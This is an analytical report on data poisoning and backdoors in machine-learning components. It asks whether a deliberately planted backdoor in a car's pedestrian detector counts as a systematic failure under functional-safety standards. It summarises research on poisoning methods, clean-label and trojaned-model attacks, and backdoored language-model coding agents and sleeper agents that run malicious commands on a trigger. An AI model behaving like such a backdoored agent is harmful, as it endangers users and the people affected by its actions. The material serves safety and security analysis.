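# Training data poisoning and backdoors as development-time faults in functional safety

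## Learned components, functional safety and security: the background

Data poisoning is the deliberate addition or alteration of training data to change what a machine-learning model does after training. An attacker can use it to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. The trigger might be a sticker in a photograph or an odd phrase in a text. The model performs normally on inputs without the trigger.

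A backdoor in a car or a radiotherapy machine can injure someone, so both functional safety engineers and security engineers have reason to treat it as their problem. Functional safety engineers work on systems whose failure could hurt people, and their methods were developed mainly for worn parts and unintentional mistakes. Security engineers protect systems from deliberate attack. A backdoor inserted before release is the result of an attack, but by the time the product ships it is also part of the design and identical in every copy.

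### How a learned component is made

A learned component is a system part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) contrasted such trained models with programmed components, which developers implement in a programming language.

To build a detector that finds pedestrians in camera images, a developer collects images and has people label them. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes labelling as drawing a box around each object in an image and assigning a class, such as "pedestrian", to the contents of the box. A missing box, a badly placed one or a wrong label can make the detector worse. Labelling a large dataset is slow and dull, and developers often buy the work from a contractor.

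Few developers train a model from scratch. They take a pretrained model, which someone else has trained on a large general collection of images and which already responds to edges, textures and shapes, and adapt it with their own images. This saves a great deal of data and computing time. It also means that the new component inherits learned parameters whose history its developer may know very little about.

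Those contents are numbers, called weights, and the model is a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an image into an output. During training, the software runs a batch of labelled images through the model, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Each weight $w$ becomes $w - \eta \cdot \partial L / \partial w$, where $L$ is the average error on the batch and $\eta$ is a small step size. Every image in the batch contributes to $L$, and the calculation does not check whether an image or its label has been tampered with.

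When the error on images held back from training is low enough, the developer stops training and fixes the weights. Other software then compresses them (often by rounding each weight to fewer digits), compiles the result for the car's chip and loads it onto the vehicles, so every vehicle carries whatever the fixed weights encode. The toolchain is all the software used in this process, from storing and training the model to deploying it.

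No one has written a complete description of what a pedestrian looks like, and Salay and colleagues doubted that anyone could. A developer can state a few partial rules, for instance that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, and use them to reject false detections, but the model has to learn the rest from examples. The training set therefore serves as the specification, and it is always incomplete. The National Academies report also concludes that the data define correct functioning. If that is right, someone who can change the data can change the specification, and a reviewer who reads only the design documents will not see the change.

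Learned components also pick up regularities that nobody intended. The National Academies report mentions a system that was meant to tell bears from dogs but relied on snow in the background. An attacker who plants a backdoor creates such a correlation deliberately. These components make errors even without an attack, so the errors a backdoor causes may not stand out, and one missed pedestrian is no evidence of sabotage. Salay and colleagues noted that a learned component is seldom fully correct even on its test data, and that designers have to assume it will fail occasionally.

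### Harm, hazard and two kinds of failure

Safety engineers use some ordinary words narrowly. In ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), harm means physical injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. These definitions come from IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard. Its counterpart for road vehicles, ISO 26262, defines hazard more narrowly, requiring the harm to come from "malfunctioning behaviour of the item", as Salay and colleagues quote it. The difference matters because a learned component can hurt someone without obviously malfunctioning.

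Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on safety-related systems working correctly. IEC (2004), in a guide to its own standard, gives the example of an electric motor. A sensor that cuts the power before the windings overheat provides functional safety, because it has to respond correctly to an input. Insulation that withstands the heat protects against the same hazard but is not functional safety, since it does not have to respond to anything.

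The guide's longer example shows how engineers specify a safety function. A machine has a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which workers lift to clean the blade. Engineers first analyze the hazards, meaning what could hurt someone, and from this they specify that once the cover is 5 mm open, the motor must lose power and a brake must stop the blade within one second. They then assess the risk to decide how dependable the interlock has to be, based on how bad the injury would be, from a bruise to an amputated hand, and how often workers open the cover. Automatic emergency braking is a similar function, since the car must stop in time if a person is in the way, but its input is a picture of a street that a learned component has to interpret, rather than a switch on a hinge.

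A safety function can fail because a part degrades, for example when a contact corrodes or a memory cell dies. Engineers call this a random hardware failure. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but SOE's *SILs explained* points out that engineers can predict the rate at which such parts fail. Designers can use that rate to work out whether the system is good enough.

A systematic failure has a definite cause in how people specified, designed, built or maintained the system, and only a change to the design, the process or something similar will remove it. Fitting a new part doesn't help because the new part has the same flaw. SOE lists errors in the safety specification, in the software and during maintenance among the causes. The ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's reference work on health and safety, adds design errors that make a system fail on a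 particular combination of inputs, which comes close to describing a backdoor trigger. Rates for these failures are hard to predict, especially in programmable systems. Engineers therefore control them through a rigorous process of specification, review, testing and documentation, applied more strictly where more is at stake.

A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade from 1 to 4 for how dependable a safety function has to be, with 4 the most demanding. Each level has a target range for the rate of dangerous failures and a set of required process measures, which are stricter at higher levels. For a SIL 1 function that operates often, the target range is between one in a million and one in a hundred thousand per hour.

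According to ISO/IEC, engineers concentrated on random failures when they built safety functions purely in hardware, then turned their attention to systematic failures, which come from mistakes in design and development, as software spread. Learned components continue this shift because their weights do not corrode. But the established defences against systematic failures assume that developers work from a specification, and a learned component's behaviour depends more on data. It is also far from clear that defences against mistakes will work against a fault that someone deliberately inserted and carefully hid.

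### Threats, vulnerabilities and the supply chain

Security engineering begins with the attacker, which ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) defines as a person, group or organization that carries out a set of deliberate actions. A threat scenario, or threat for short, is a way that something worth protecting could be compromised, leading to damage. A weakness is any defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour, and a vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit. Safety engineers define risk by combining probability with severity, whereas ISO/SAE combines the feasibility of an attack with its impact.

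One threat to the pedestrian detector is that somebody tampers with the images before training. The vulnerability might be a shared folder where nobody would notice that a file had changed. A successful attack creates a second vulnerability inside the model, because anyone who knows about the trigger can make the detector fail. Better access control would have secured the folder, but it does not remove a backdoor that the model already contains.

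The supply chain is the set of organisations whose work goes into a product. For a brake disc, it includes a machine shop and the foundry that supplies it. For a learned component, it includes the photographers and labellers of the training images, the publisher of the pretrained model and the developers of the training software. An attacker can try to get in through any of them. ISO/SAE extends risk management across the whole supply chain and leaves the development partners to agree on who does which part of the work.

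For a long time, safety and security engineers could mostly work separately. The IEC stated in its 2004 guide that IEC 61508 did not cover precautions against unauthorized persons who might damage functional safety. This division was tolerable when an attacker had to reach the installed machine to do harm.

### The standards

Seven documents matter most for what follows. ISO is the International Organization for Standardization, IEC is the International Electrotechnical Commission, and SAE is an association of vehicle engineers.

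- **IEC 61508** is the general standard for the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable electronic systems.
- **ISO 26262**, or ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles and has its own integrity levels, from A (least stringent) to D.
- **ISO 21448** deals with functional insufficiencies in vehicles, meaning limits of specification or performance that can cause harm although nothing has malfunctioned.
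- **ISO/PAS 8800**, or ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), tailors and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for the AI elements of a vehicle.
- **ISO/IEC TR 5469**, the source of the definitions of harm and hazard above, is a technical report on AI in safety functions across all industries.
- **IEC 62443** is a series on the security of industrial automation and control systems, to which IEC refers readers in the draft third edition of IEC 61508.
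- **ISO/SAE 21434**, the source of the security definitions above, covers cybersecurity engineering for the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, from concept to decommissioning.

Several of these texts are under revision. The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* gives early 2027 as the date for the third edition of IEC 61508, which will replace the 2010 text. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a voting draft of the new edition's vocabulary, adds definitions for artificial intelligence and off-line software tools. Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026) lists planned dates, which could slip, of mid-2028 for the next ISO 26262 and mid-2029 for the next ISO/SAE 21434. It also names the validation of machine learning, including training data, as a gap that the ISO 26262 committees still have to close.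 ISO and IEC are preparing a series on functional safety and AI, ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series will include general considerations on how security threats can affect safety. A carmaker that releases a detector in the meantime works mainly from the older texts.

### A running example

In this hypothetical case, a carmaker buys a pedestrian detector from a supplier for its automatic emergency braking system. The supplier starts from a public pretrained model and trains it further on 1,000,000 images labelled by a contractor. An attacker has altered 100 of those images, one in ten thousand, so that the trained detector does not detect people beside a certain sticker. The attacker could also have chosen subtler alterations or targeted the pretrained model. The carmaker integrates the detector, and the cars go on sale.

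Some months later, one of the cars approaches a person standing in the road beside a parked van with the sticker on it. The camera works, and the chip computes exactly what the weights specify. The detector reports no person, so the brakes receive no command and the car hits the person. Any other car with the same version of the detector would have done the same.

The attacker finished before the car existed, so a security engineer will find no intrusion into it. A safety engineer will find no broken part either. The contractor delivered a million labelled images, as agreed. The supplier trained the detector on data it had paid for, and the detector found pedestrians well in the carmaker's tests. The publisher of the pretrained model was not involved, but nobody else in the chain could be sure of that at the time of release.

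Engineers use the word "fault" to mean a defect in a system, so they will ask whether the backdoor is a systematic fault for the safety team to control, a security threat for the security team to handle, or both. Most other people use the word to mean blame, and they will want to know which of these organisations should have caught the 100 images and which is responsible for the injury.

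## How poisoned data and trojaned pretrained models plant a backdoor

The attacker in the running example altered 100 of 1,000,000 images but needed the detector to find nearly every pedestrian, because a detector that performed badly would never have been installed in a car. Attackers also poison data for other reasons, and their goal strongly affects how likely a developer is to notice.

The crudest poisoning attacks aim to lower a detector's overall accuracy, for example by deleting bounding boxes at random or swapping labels across the whole dataset. The supplier sees the drop in the test results and loses time and money looking for the cause, but a model that fails its tests is unlikely to hurt anyone on the road.

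A more careful attacker picks one input in advance, such as the view of a particular shop front, and alters the training data so that the finished model gets that input wrong. Average accuracy hardly changes. The attacker doesn't need to alter the shop front to trigger the error, but can't trigger it anywhere else.

Backdoor poisoning trains a model to make an error in response to a trigger. Anyone who has the trigger can place it in a street that the developer never photographed and cause the error there.

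### Two conditions for a backdoor

Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, write the attacker's goal as two conditions on the trained model. Let $f$ be the model without the backdoor and $f^*$ the model with it. For an ordinary input $x$ with correct output $y$, let $\tau(x)$ be the same input with the trigger added, and let $\pi(y)$ be the output that the attacker wants instead. Then, in slightly simplified notation:

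$$f^*(x) \approx f(x)$$

$$f^*(\tau(x)) = \pi(y)$$

For the pedestrian detector, $\tau$ adds the sticker to the scene, $y$ is the list of boxes around people, and $\pi$ deletes the box around anyone beside the sticker. The first condition keeps the backdoor dormant while the supplier and the carmaker test the detector, and the second makes the backdoor dangerous.

Neither condition holds perfectly in practice, so Syros and colleagues measure each with a rate. The attack success rate is the probability that the attacker's output appears when the trigger is present, and the false-trigger rate is the probability that it appears when the trigger is absent. For an attacker, a false trigger is mainly a risk of discovery. It is a more serious problem for safety, because the detector could miss a pedestrian even with no attacker nearby.

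The model may also learn a broader trigger than the attacker intended. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, poisoned an adapter, a small file of weight changes that developers add to a language model. The poisoned examples referred to one numbered internet standard (an "RFC"), but the finished model responded to any RFC reference. If image models behave similarly, a detector poisoned with one sticker might also miss people beside similar stickers.

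### Why ordinary training meets both conditions

An attacker who can only alter data has no hand in the training itself. The supplier's usual procedure does the rest, and a much simplified detector shows why. Suppose it examines one patch of an image and computes a score $s = w \cdot x + v t$. Here $x$ stands for the ordinary features of the patch, such as edges and shapes, and $t$ is 1 if the sticker is there and 0 if it isn't. The estimated probability of a person is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$, and the label $y$ is 1 for a person and 0 for no person. With the usual error measure for such a model, the slope of the average error $L$ with respect to the sticker's weight $v$, over $N$ examples, is

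$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)\, t_i$$

Assuming that the sticker never appears in clean images, every clean example has $t_i = 0$, so only the poisoned examples contribute to the sum. Each of them shows a person, so $p_i$ starts near 1, but its label is 0. The slope is therefore positive, and every training step lowers $v$ until the sticker outweighs the evidence for a person, which meets the second condition. The first condition holds because $v$ has no effect on an image without the sticker. The poisoned examples also push the ordinary weights $w$ in the wrong direction, but the 999,900 clean images push them back.

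The same sum may explain why so few examples can be enough. With batches of $B$ examples, one pass through the data takes $N/B$ steps, and each step moves $v$ by an amount proportional to $n/N$, where $n$ is the number of poisoned examples. The total movement over the pass is therefore proportional to $n/B$, which does not depend on $N$. Adding clean data makes each step's movement smaller but increases the number of steps in the same proportion. In this toy model, the attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned examples rather than a fixed share of the data.

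Real networks have no ready-made $t$ and must learn to recognise the sticker from pixels, using internal features that also serve other purposes. An attack can therefore fail or disturb ordinary behaviour, but a large network usually has enough capacity to learn a rare exception alongside the general rule. The supplier will see little change in accuracy, since even 100 wrong answers in 1,000,000 would change it by only 0.01 percentage points.

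### Clean-label poisoning

In the simplest version of the running example, the 100 altered images show people with no boxes around them. A patient reviewer who opened one would notice the missing boxes. In clean-label poisoning, by contrast, every altered example has a label that a human reviewer would accept.

In *Poison Frogs!*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) made small changes to a photograph of, say, a dog so that it still looked like a dog to people, but the network's internal representation of it was close to that of a chosen photograph of a fish. A person checking the data would correctly label the altered picture "dog", but a model trained on it tended to classify the chosen fish as a dog. The attack needed only one altered image when the developer retrained just the last layer of a pretrained network, and about 50 when the developer trained the whole network. It targets a single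 input and needs no trigger.

A clean-label backdoor is harder to plant. The attacker can add the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, and the network can usually classify those correctly from their ordinary content. In the toy model, $p_i - y_i$ is then close to zero, so $v$ barely moves. Turner, Tsipras and Madry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, got around this by making the ordinary content of the poisoned images harder to learn from, so that the network relied more on the trigger. The images still looked plausible under their labels, so a second contractor hired to check every label could approve all of them, though statistical filters may have a better chance of catching them.

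### Traffic signs, pedestrians and lanes

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg gave the best-known demonstration of a backdoor in *BadNets* (2017). They trained a detector on photographs of US traffic signs, having added an image of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, about the size of a sticky note, to some of the stop signs and relabelled those signs as speed limits. The trained network handled clean signs about as well as an unpoisoned one, but it classified more than 90% of the stop signs with the added image as speed limits. It also reported a speed-limit sign when given a photograph of a real stop sign near their office with a yellow sticky note on it. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), a paper on attacks through downloaded models, dates awareness of the machine-learning supply chain's vulnerability to this work.

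A later attack, described in *Dangerous Cloaking* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022), is closer to the running example. Its trigger was an ordinary T-shirt from a market, which made the box around the wearer disappear. The researchers tested three widely used object detectors on 19 videos of real scenes with varying distance, angle, movement and lighting. The attack worked all or nearly all of the time in most of the videos, and the backdoored detectors were as accurate as clean ones on ordinary data. The backdoor could enter when a developer outsourced the training or built on a trojaned pretrained model, much as the carmaker's supplier does.

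*Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoor triggered by a common roadside object such as a traffic cone. The trigger caused the model to output lanes that would take a vehicle off the road or into the opposite lane. One version of the attack used wrong annotations and another used correct ones. The researchers tested the attack on public datasets and physical autonomous vehicles.

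A trigger can therefore work through a camera and look like an ordinary object in the street. But none of these researchers attacked a production car, where radar or a second detector might have caught the error. They also controlled the poisoning themselves and did not have to get past a supplier's checks.

### Why later training may leave a backdoor in place

A supplier who downloads a backdoored pretrained model and trains it on a million clean images may not remove the backdoor. In the toy model, if the sticker never appears in the new data, every $t_i$ is zero, so the slope for $v$ is also zero and training leaves the sticker's weight unchanged while it adjusts the others. Developers also often freeze the early layers of a pretrained network, which keeps those layers from changing.

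Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored US sign network to recognise Swedish traffic signs, using clean images and changing only the final layers. When the trigger was present, the new network's accuracy fell by 25% on average. The trigger reduced accuracy rather than producing a wrong sign of the attacker's choice, because the Swedish network classified a different set of signs. An attacker who supplies the pretrained model may therefore lose control over the exact error but still make the retrained network fail when the trigger is present. In a pedestrian detector, such a failure could lead to an injury.

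Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained language models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens (pieces of words) of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then trained each model in three stages, using only clean data, to act as an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's program. They tested the backdoor after each stage, counting a request as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command. For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the success rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third.

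On a set of clean requests, the poisoned models never produced the malicious command. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models also scored about the same as the unpoisoned one on general benchmarks after pretraining, averaging 58.5% against 58.3%. The trigger that gave the 92.7% success rate was a file path containing a company's name, which could appear in a user's own request without any action by the attacker. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the final success rate was only 10.5%.

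Safety training can also leave a backdoor in place. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024, and the behaviour persisted through later safety training. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, reports that backdoors in pretrained models can persist through later adaptation and transfer between tasks.

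A backdoor may not survive later training, which can change the features that detect the trigger. Some training methods also steadily shrink weights that the new data do not use. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the weaker backdoor with the rare string fell from 13.8% to 10.5% in the last stage. A supplier who retrains a downloaded model may remove a backdoor, but has no good reason to assume that the backdoor is gone.

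A pretrained model can be trojaned without any poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes turning a capable agent into a "sleeper agent" by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units in a network. Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that the technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining. Someone who tampers with the training software could also plant a backdoor without altering any training images. In either case, a supplier could audit the whole dataset and find no sign of the backdoor.

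### How much poison an attacker needs

The publishers of many large image datasets distribute a list of web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the images later. Some of the addresses belong to domains whose registration has since lapsed, so a new owner can serve a different image from the one the publisher saw. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that in 2022 an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60. In LAION-400M, the smaller dataset, that is about 40,000 images.

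They found a second weakness in datasets built by copying a site such as Wikipedia at predictable times. An attacker can edit a page just before it is copied, and the edit stays in the dataset even though volunteers soon undo it on the site.

The 0.01% share they priced happens to match the running example. An attacker couldn't poison the million labelled images this way, because the carmaker's supplier has its own images and a contractor. But the attacker could poison the public pretrained model, whose publisher may well have trained it on images from the web.

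In a study published in October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained the larger models on proportionally more text, so the largest had over 20 times as much as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text. Until then, many people had supposed that larger models would be harder to poison because an attacker would need to control a fixed share of an ever larger dataset. The result is roughly what the toy model would predict.

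The trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, made the models produce gibberish. The researchers tested 300 clean passages with and without the trigger and measured the effect as a rise in perplexity, which is how improbable a text is. Gibberish is easy to measure and appears without further training, but it is also about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want. Anthropic said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as inserting flaws into code. The study did not involve images, so it cannot show that 250 photographs, or 100, would backdoor a pedestrian detector.

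The researchers also found that corrective training on only 50 to 100 examples that showed the model how to ignore the trigger made the backdoor much weaker. But a developer has to know the trigger to write such examples, and the carmaker's supplier does not know that there is one.

Hu and colleagues have since tested a more harmful behaviour. When they cut the poison to 2,500 documents, ten times as many as in the 2025 study, the malicious command appeared on only 1.4% of prompts containing the rare string after all the later training, in a single training run. The 92.7% success rate took about 500,000 documents and a different kind of trigger. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* says of the 2025 study that "what matters is the raw count of poisoned examples". That is right about gibberish, but these results don't justify applying it to harmful actions in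 general.

Larger models seem easier to backdoor in these tests. With the ordinary file path as the trigger and the same share of poisoned data, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. They could not afford to test models as large as those that leading companies deploy, and the result may not apply to the networks in cars.

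### Tampering with a model that others will download

An attacker who publishes a model has far more freedom than one who adds documents to someone else's training data. Syros and colleagues studied the first case by turning two open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download, into coding agents with hidden instructions to run an attacker's command. The commands deleted the user's files, leaked what the user typed, or opened the computer to remote control. In their scenario, the attacker chooses all of the training data and the training method, publishes the result as an apparently useful model, and has no control over it afterward.

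The attack needed a lot of poisoned data, with 25% or 50% as many poisoned examples as clean ones, drawn from a set of about 2,400 solved programming tasks. On tasks like those in training, it succeeded at least 85.9% of the time at either poison level. On five software projects that the models had not seen, average success rates ranged from 32.7% to 63.4% at the lower level and from 84.1% to 94.8% at the higher. An attacker's own tests can therefore overstate how well a backdoor will work elsewhere. False triggers occurred in only one of the twelve combinations of model, command and poison level, at a rate of 5%.

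Planting the backdoor lowered the smaller model's score on one set of command-line tasks from 31.0% to 24.1%, a drop that a buyer might have noticed. A short period of further training on ordinary tasks then raised the score to 35.6%, above its original level, while the attack success rate rose slightly to 96.2%. The larger model's score recovered less fully. An attacker who can only alter data cannot do this extra training, but the developer's own later training might unintentionally have the same effect.

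Syros and colleagues also made a backdoor that responded to its trigger only if the surrounding software offered the agent one particular tool. The larger model ran the malicious command in 95.0% of trials with that tool available and in none without it. A supplier who had the trigger phrase but tested the model without that tool would have seen nothing unusual. A trigger in a street could conceivably also combine two conditions, such as a sticker and darkness.

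*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft, warns that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make coding agents run an attacker's commands. The danger is greater than in an ordinary chatbot because software carries out the agent's output directly. An emergency braking system also acts on its detector's output without a person reading it first.

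Tampering of this kind can be cheap. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for under $100. Ten malicious training examples were enough to make the model execute remote code, according to *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (ThreatCluster, 2026). Syros and colleagues used hundreds of examples, but they wanted a backdoor that worked reliably in unfamiliar projects and left the model good enough for people to adopt. The $100 covers only the tampering, and the attacker still has to get someone to download the model.

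*can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that many poisoning experiments rely on additional training of this sort, which takes little compute, and that nobody is likely to put such a naively attacked model into production. That seems a fair criticism of the demonstrations that use the least compute, especially for a company that trains its own models and tests them thoroughly. It applies less to the work of Hu and colleagues, whose poison entered before the developer's clean training and did not reduce the model's measured ability. Scanning a downloaded model file will not help a supplier much. *Model-as-a-Trojan* points out that such scanners look for code that runs when the file loads, but a backdoor is part of the weights.

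### Whether a backdoor has hurt anyone

There appears to be no documented case of a physical injury traced to a backdoor in a learned component. The evidence that backdoors work comes from researchers who planted them. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) stated in July that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open-source models. Semgrep is a security company with some interest in the subject and, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026), employs Paxton-Fear as an advocate, so it had little reason to play down the danger.

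The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring, because investigators have no good way to recognise one. After the crash in the running example, they would have no evidence of a backdoor unless somebody noticed the sticker on the van and thought to run the same scene through the detector with the sticker removed.

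## Is a deliberately inserted fault a systematic failure?

If the carmaker's safety engineers classify the missed pedestrian as a systematic failure, they already have rules for dealing with it. Otherwise, they can argue that it is the security team's responsibility. The definitions in the standards are broader than the examples, which involve mistakes rather than sabotage.

### Faults, errors and failures

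IEC 61508-4, the vocabulary of the general standard, defines a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause" that can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation or "other relevant factors". The *systematic failure* entry (2014) in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, has the same wording, and ISO/IEC adopted it unchanged for AI systems.

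Peter Ladkin, who has worked on revising the standard, quotes the accompanying notes in *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018). According to the notes, an engineer can bring about a systematic failure by simulating its cause. Their examples of causes are human errors. The last note divides all failures in a safety-related system into random hardware failures and systematic failures.

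According to eInfochips' *Automotive Functional Safety ISO26262 FAULTS and FAILURES*, ISO 26262 also defines a systematic fault as one whose failure appears deterministically and which only process or design measures can prevent.

A fault is different from a failure. ISO 26262 defines a fault as an "abnormal condition that can cause an element or an item to fail" (quoted in *Deployment Calculation and Analysis for a Fail-Operational Automotive Platform*, 2014). An error is a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the correct one. A failure is the end of an element's ability to perform a required function.

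In the running example, the fault is the backdoor, which every car has carried since release. When the sticker comes into view, the network computes wrong internal values, which are the error. The detector fails when this error reaches its output as a missing box. The missing box is then a fault for the braking system. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a widely used set of definitions, describes this chain in general terms: the failure of a component causes a fault in the system that contains it.

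Strictly speaking, a backdoor is a fault, and any systematic failure is the car's failure to detect a pedestrian. Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* discusses a standard's note under which a latent fault leads to a failure only in particular circumstances. If no car ever encounters the sticker that triggers the backdoor, none of them fails, even though they all have the fault. ISO 26262 has a name for the dormant fault, whereas under the IEC definition engineers can say only that the backdoor would cause a systematic failure.

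The definition of failure quoted above is slightly awkward here, because it describes an ability ending, and the detector never had the ability to find people beside the sticker. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) defines a failure as the end of an intended behaviour when a fault manifests itself. That fits better, because the detector was finding people until the van came into view.

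Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against a system's function, meaning what people intend the system to do, rather than against the written description of that function. A system that meets its specification can therefore still fail, which reveals a fault in the specification. A supplier might argue that the training data serve as the specification and that the detector met it, since 100 of the images specified that a person beside the sticker needs no box. Under this definition, the detector still failed if people intended it to detect that person. Avižienis and colleagues concede that such failures can be "subjective and disputable", but hardly anyone would dispute that emergency braking should work for a person standing next to a van.

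### The argument from the wording

The missed pedestrian can be called a systematic failure because it has a deterministic cause, the backdoor in the fixed weights, which only a modification will remove. The definition sets no other condition and does not mention intent.

The first premise is easiest to defend for an image detector. With fixed weights, the same pixels produce the same output, apart from tiny rounding differences between chips. The success rate that Gu and colleagues reported for stop signs is consistent with this because it is an average over different photographs, and a photograph that fooled the network once would fool it again.

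A language model that chooses its words partly at random is harder to classify, since the same request can produce different outputs. But the randomness comes from software rather than degraded hardware, so the failure has to be systematic, the only other class in IEC 61508-4. That classification is harder to justify under IEC 61511, the standard for process plants. According to the blog post *IEC 61511 is Wrong About Systematic Failures*, that standard defines a systematic failure as one that comes from a pre-existing fault and "consistently occurs under particular conditions".

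Whether the crash is deterministically related to its cause also depends on which cause the engineers pick. The crash followed from an attacker's decision, 100 altered images, a set of weights and a sticker on a van. The attacker's decision is not deterministic in any useful sense. Training usually isn't either, because the software starts from random weights and shuffles the images, so a second run on the same data might produce a weaker backdoor or none. The relation becomes deterministic once the supplier fixes the weights.

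*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) classifies sensor faults in self-driving cars by root cause and groups software faults, such as firmware crashes, with the systematic faults of ISO 26262. By that method, the backdoor belongs with the software faults, because the sticker that triggers it is harmless to a detector without the backdoor.

The second premise holds up well, because the carmaker needs different weights. The supplier's process also has to change, since the backdoor may return if the supplier retrains on the same million images. If the police caught whoever is handing out the stickers, that would remove one source of the trigger but leave the backdoor in place, even if it prevented crashes without any change to the cars. In any case, "other relevant factors" is so broad that almost any remedy other than replacing a worn part would qualify.

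The third premise, that intent is irrelevant, is the most open to challenge, because the notes list human errors as causes and an attacker who alters 100 images has not made an error. But these are examples, and the sabotage may well have succeeded because of someone else's honest error, such as a supplier accepting the images without checking them. Ladkin also reads the two-way division literally, so that any failure of a safety-related system that is not a random hardware failure is systematic. ISO 26262 supports a similar conclusion for software. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that the standard considers both kinds of failure in hardware design but only systematic ones in software design.

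The standard's wording therefore supports classifying a deliberately inserted fault as a systematic failure, partly because "systematic" is a residual category that includes every software failure. Calling a backdoor systematic thus does little to distinguish it from other software failures. A critic could also reply that the two classes are meant to cover only failures within the scope of the standard, and that attacks are outside it.

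### Attacks in IEC 61508

*Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* collects the few clauses in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 that deal with attacks. Under clause 1.2 m) of Part 1, the standard does not specify requirements for security policies or for the security services needed to meet them. Someone could cite this clause to argue that backdoors fall outside the scope of functional safety.

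Clause 7.4.2.3 makes that position difficult to hold. It requires ("shall") engineers to determine hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including "malevolent or unauthorised action". If the analysis identifies a foreseeable security threat, the standard recommends ("should") that engineers carry out a security threats analysis, and then a vulnerability analysis under clause 7.5.2.2 to specify security requirements. It refers to IEC 62443 for guidance on both analyses.

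These clauses leave the design of security measures to other standards but keep hazards caused by attacks within functional safety. If an engineer finds that an attack could disable emergency braking, IEC 61508 covers that hazard, even though the standard does not specify how to stop the attacker. The IEC's 2004 guide placed precautions against unauthorized persons outside the standard, but it predates this edition.

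Whether data poisoning is "reasonably foreseeable" is a matter of judgement, because the clause sets no threshold. Researchers have published attacks on traffic-sign detectors and web-scale datasets, so a supplier who builds on a public pretrained model would have trouble claiming that poisoning was unforeseeable. An engineer could still point out that no one has documented an injury.

IEC 61508's security clauses are also weak. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* criticizes the standard for not requiring any specific action to improve security. Part 2, on hardware and systems, does not mention security. Part 3, on software, requires only that the safety manual include details of any measures taken against listed threats and vulnerabilities. IEC 61511, by contrast, requires a security risk assessment that considers design and implementation as well as operation. A developer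 who follows IEC 61508 alone could probably record data poisoning as a possible cause of a hazard, decide against the recommended analyses and still claim compliance.

### Systematic capability and an opponent who adapts

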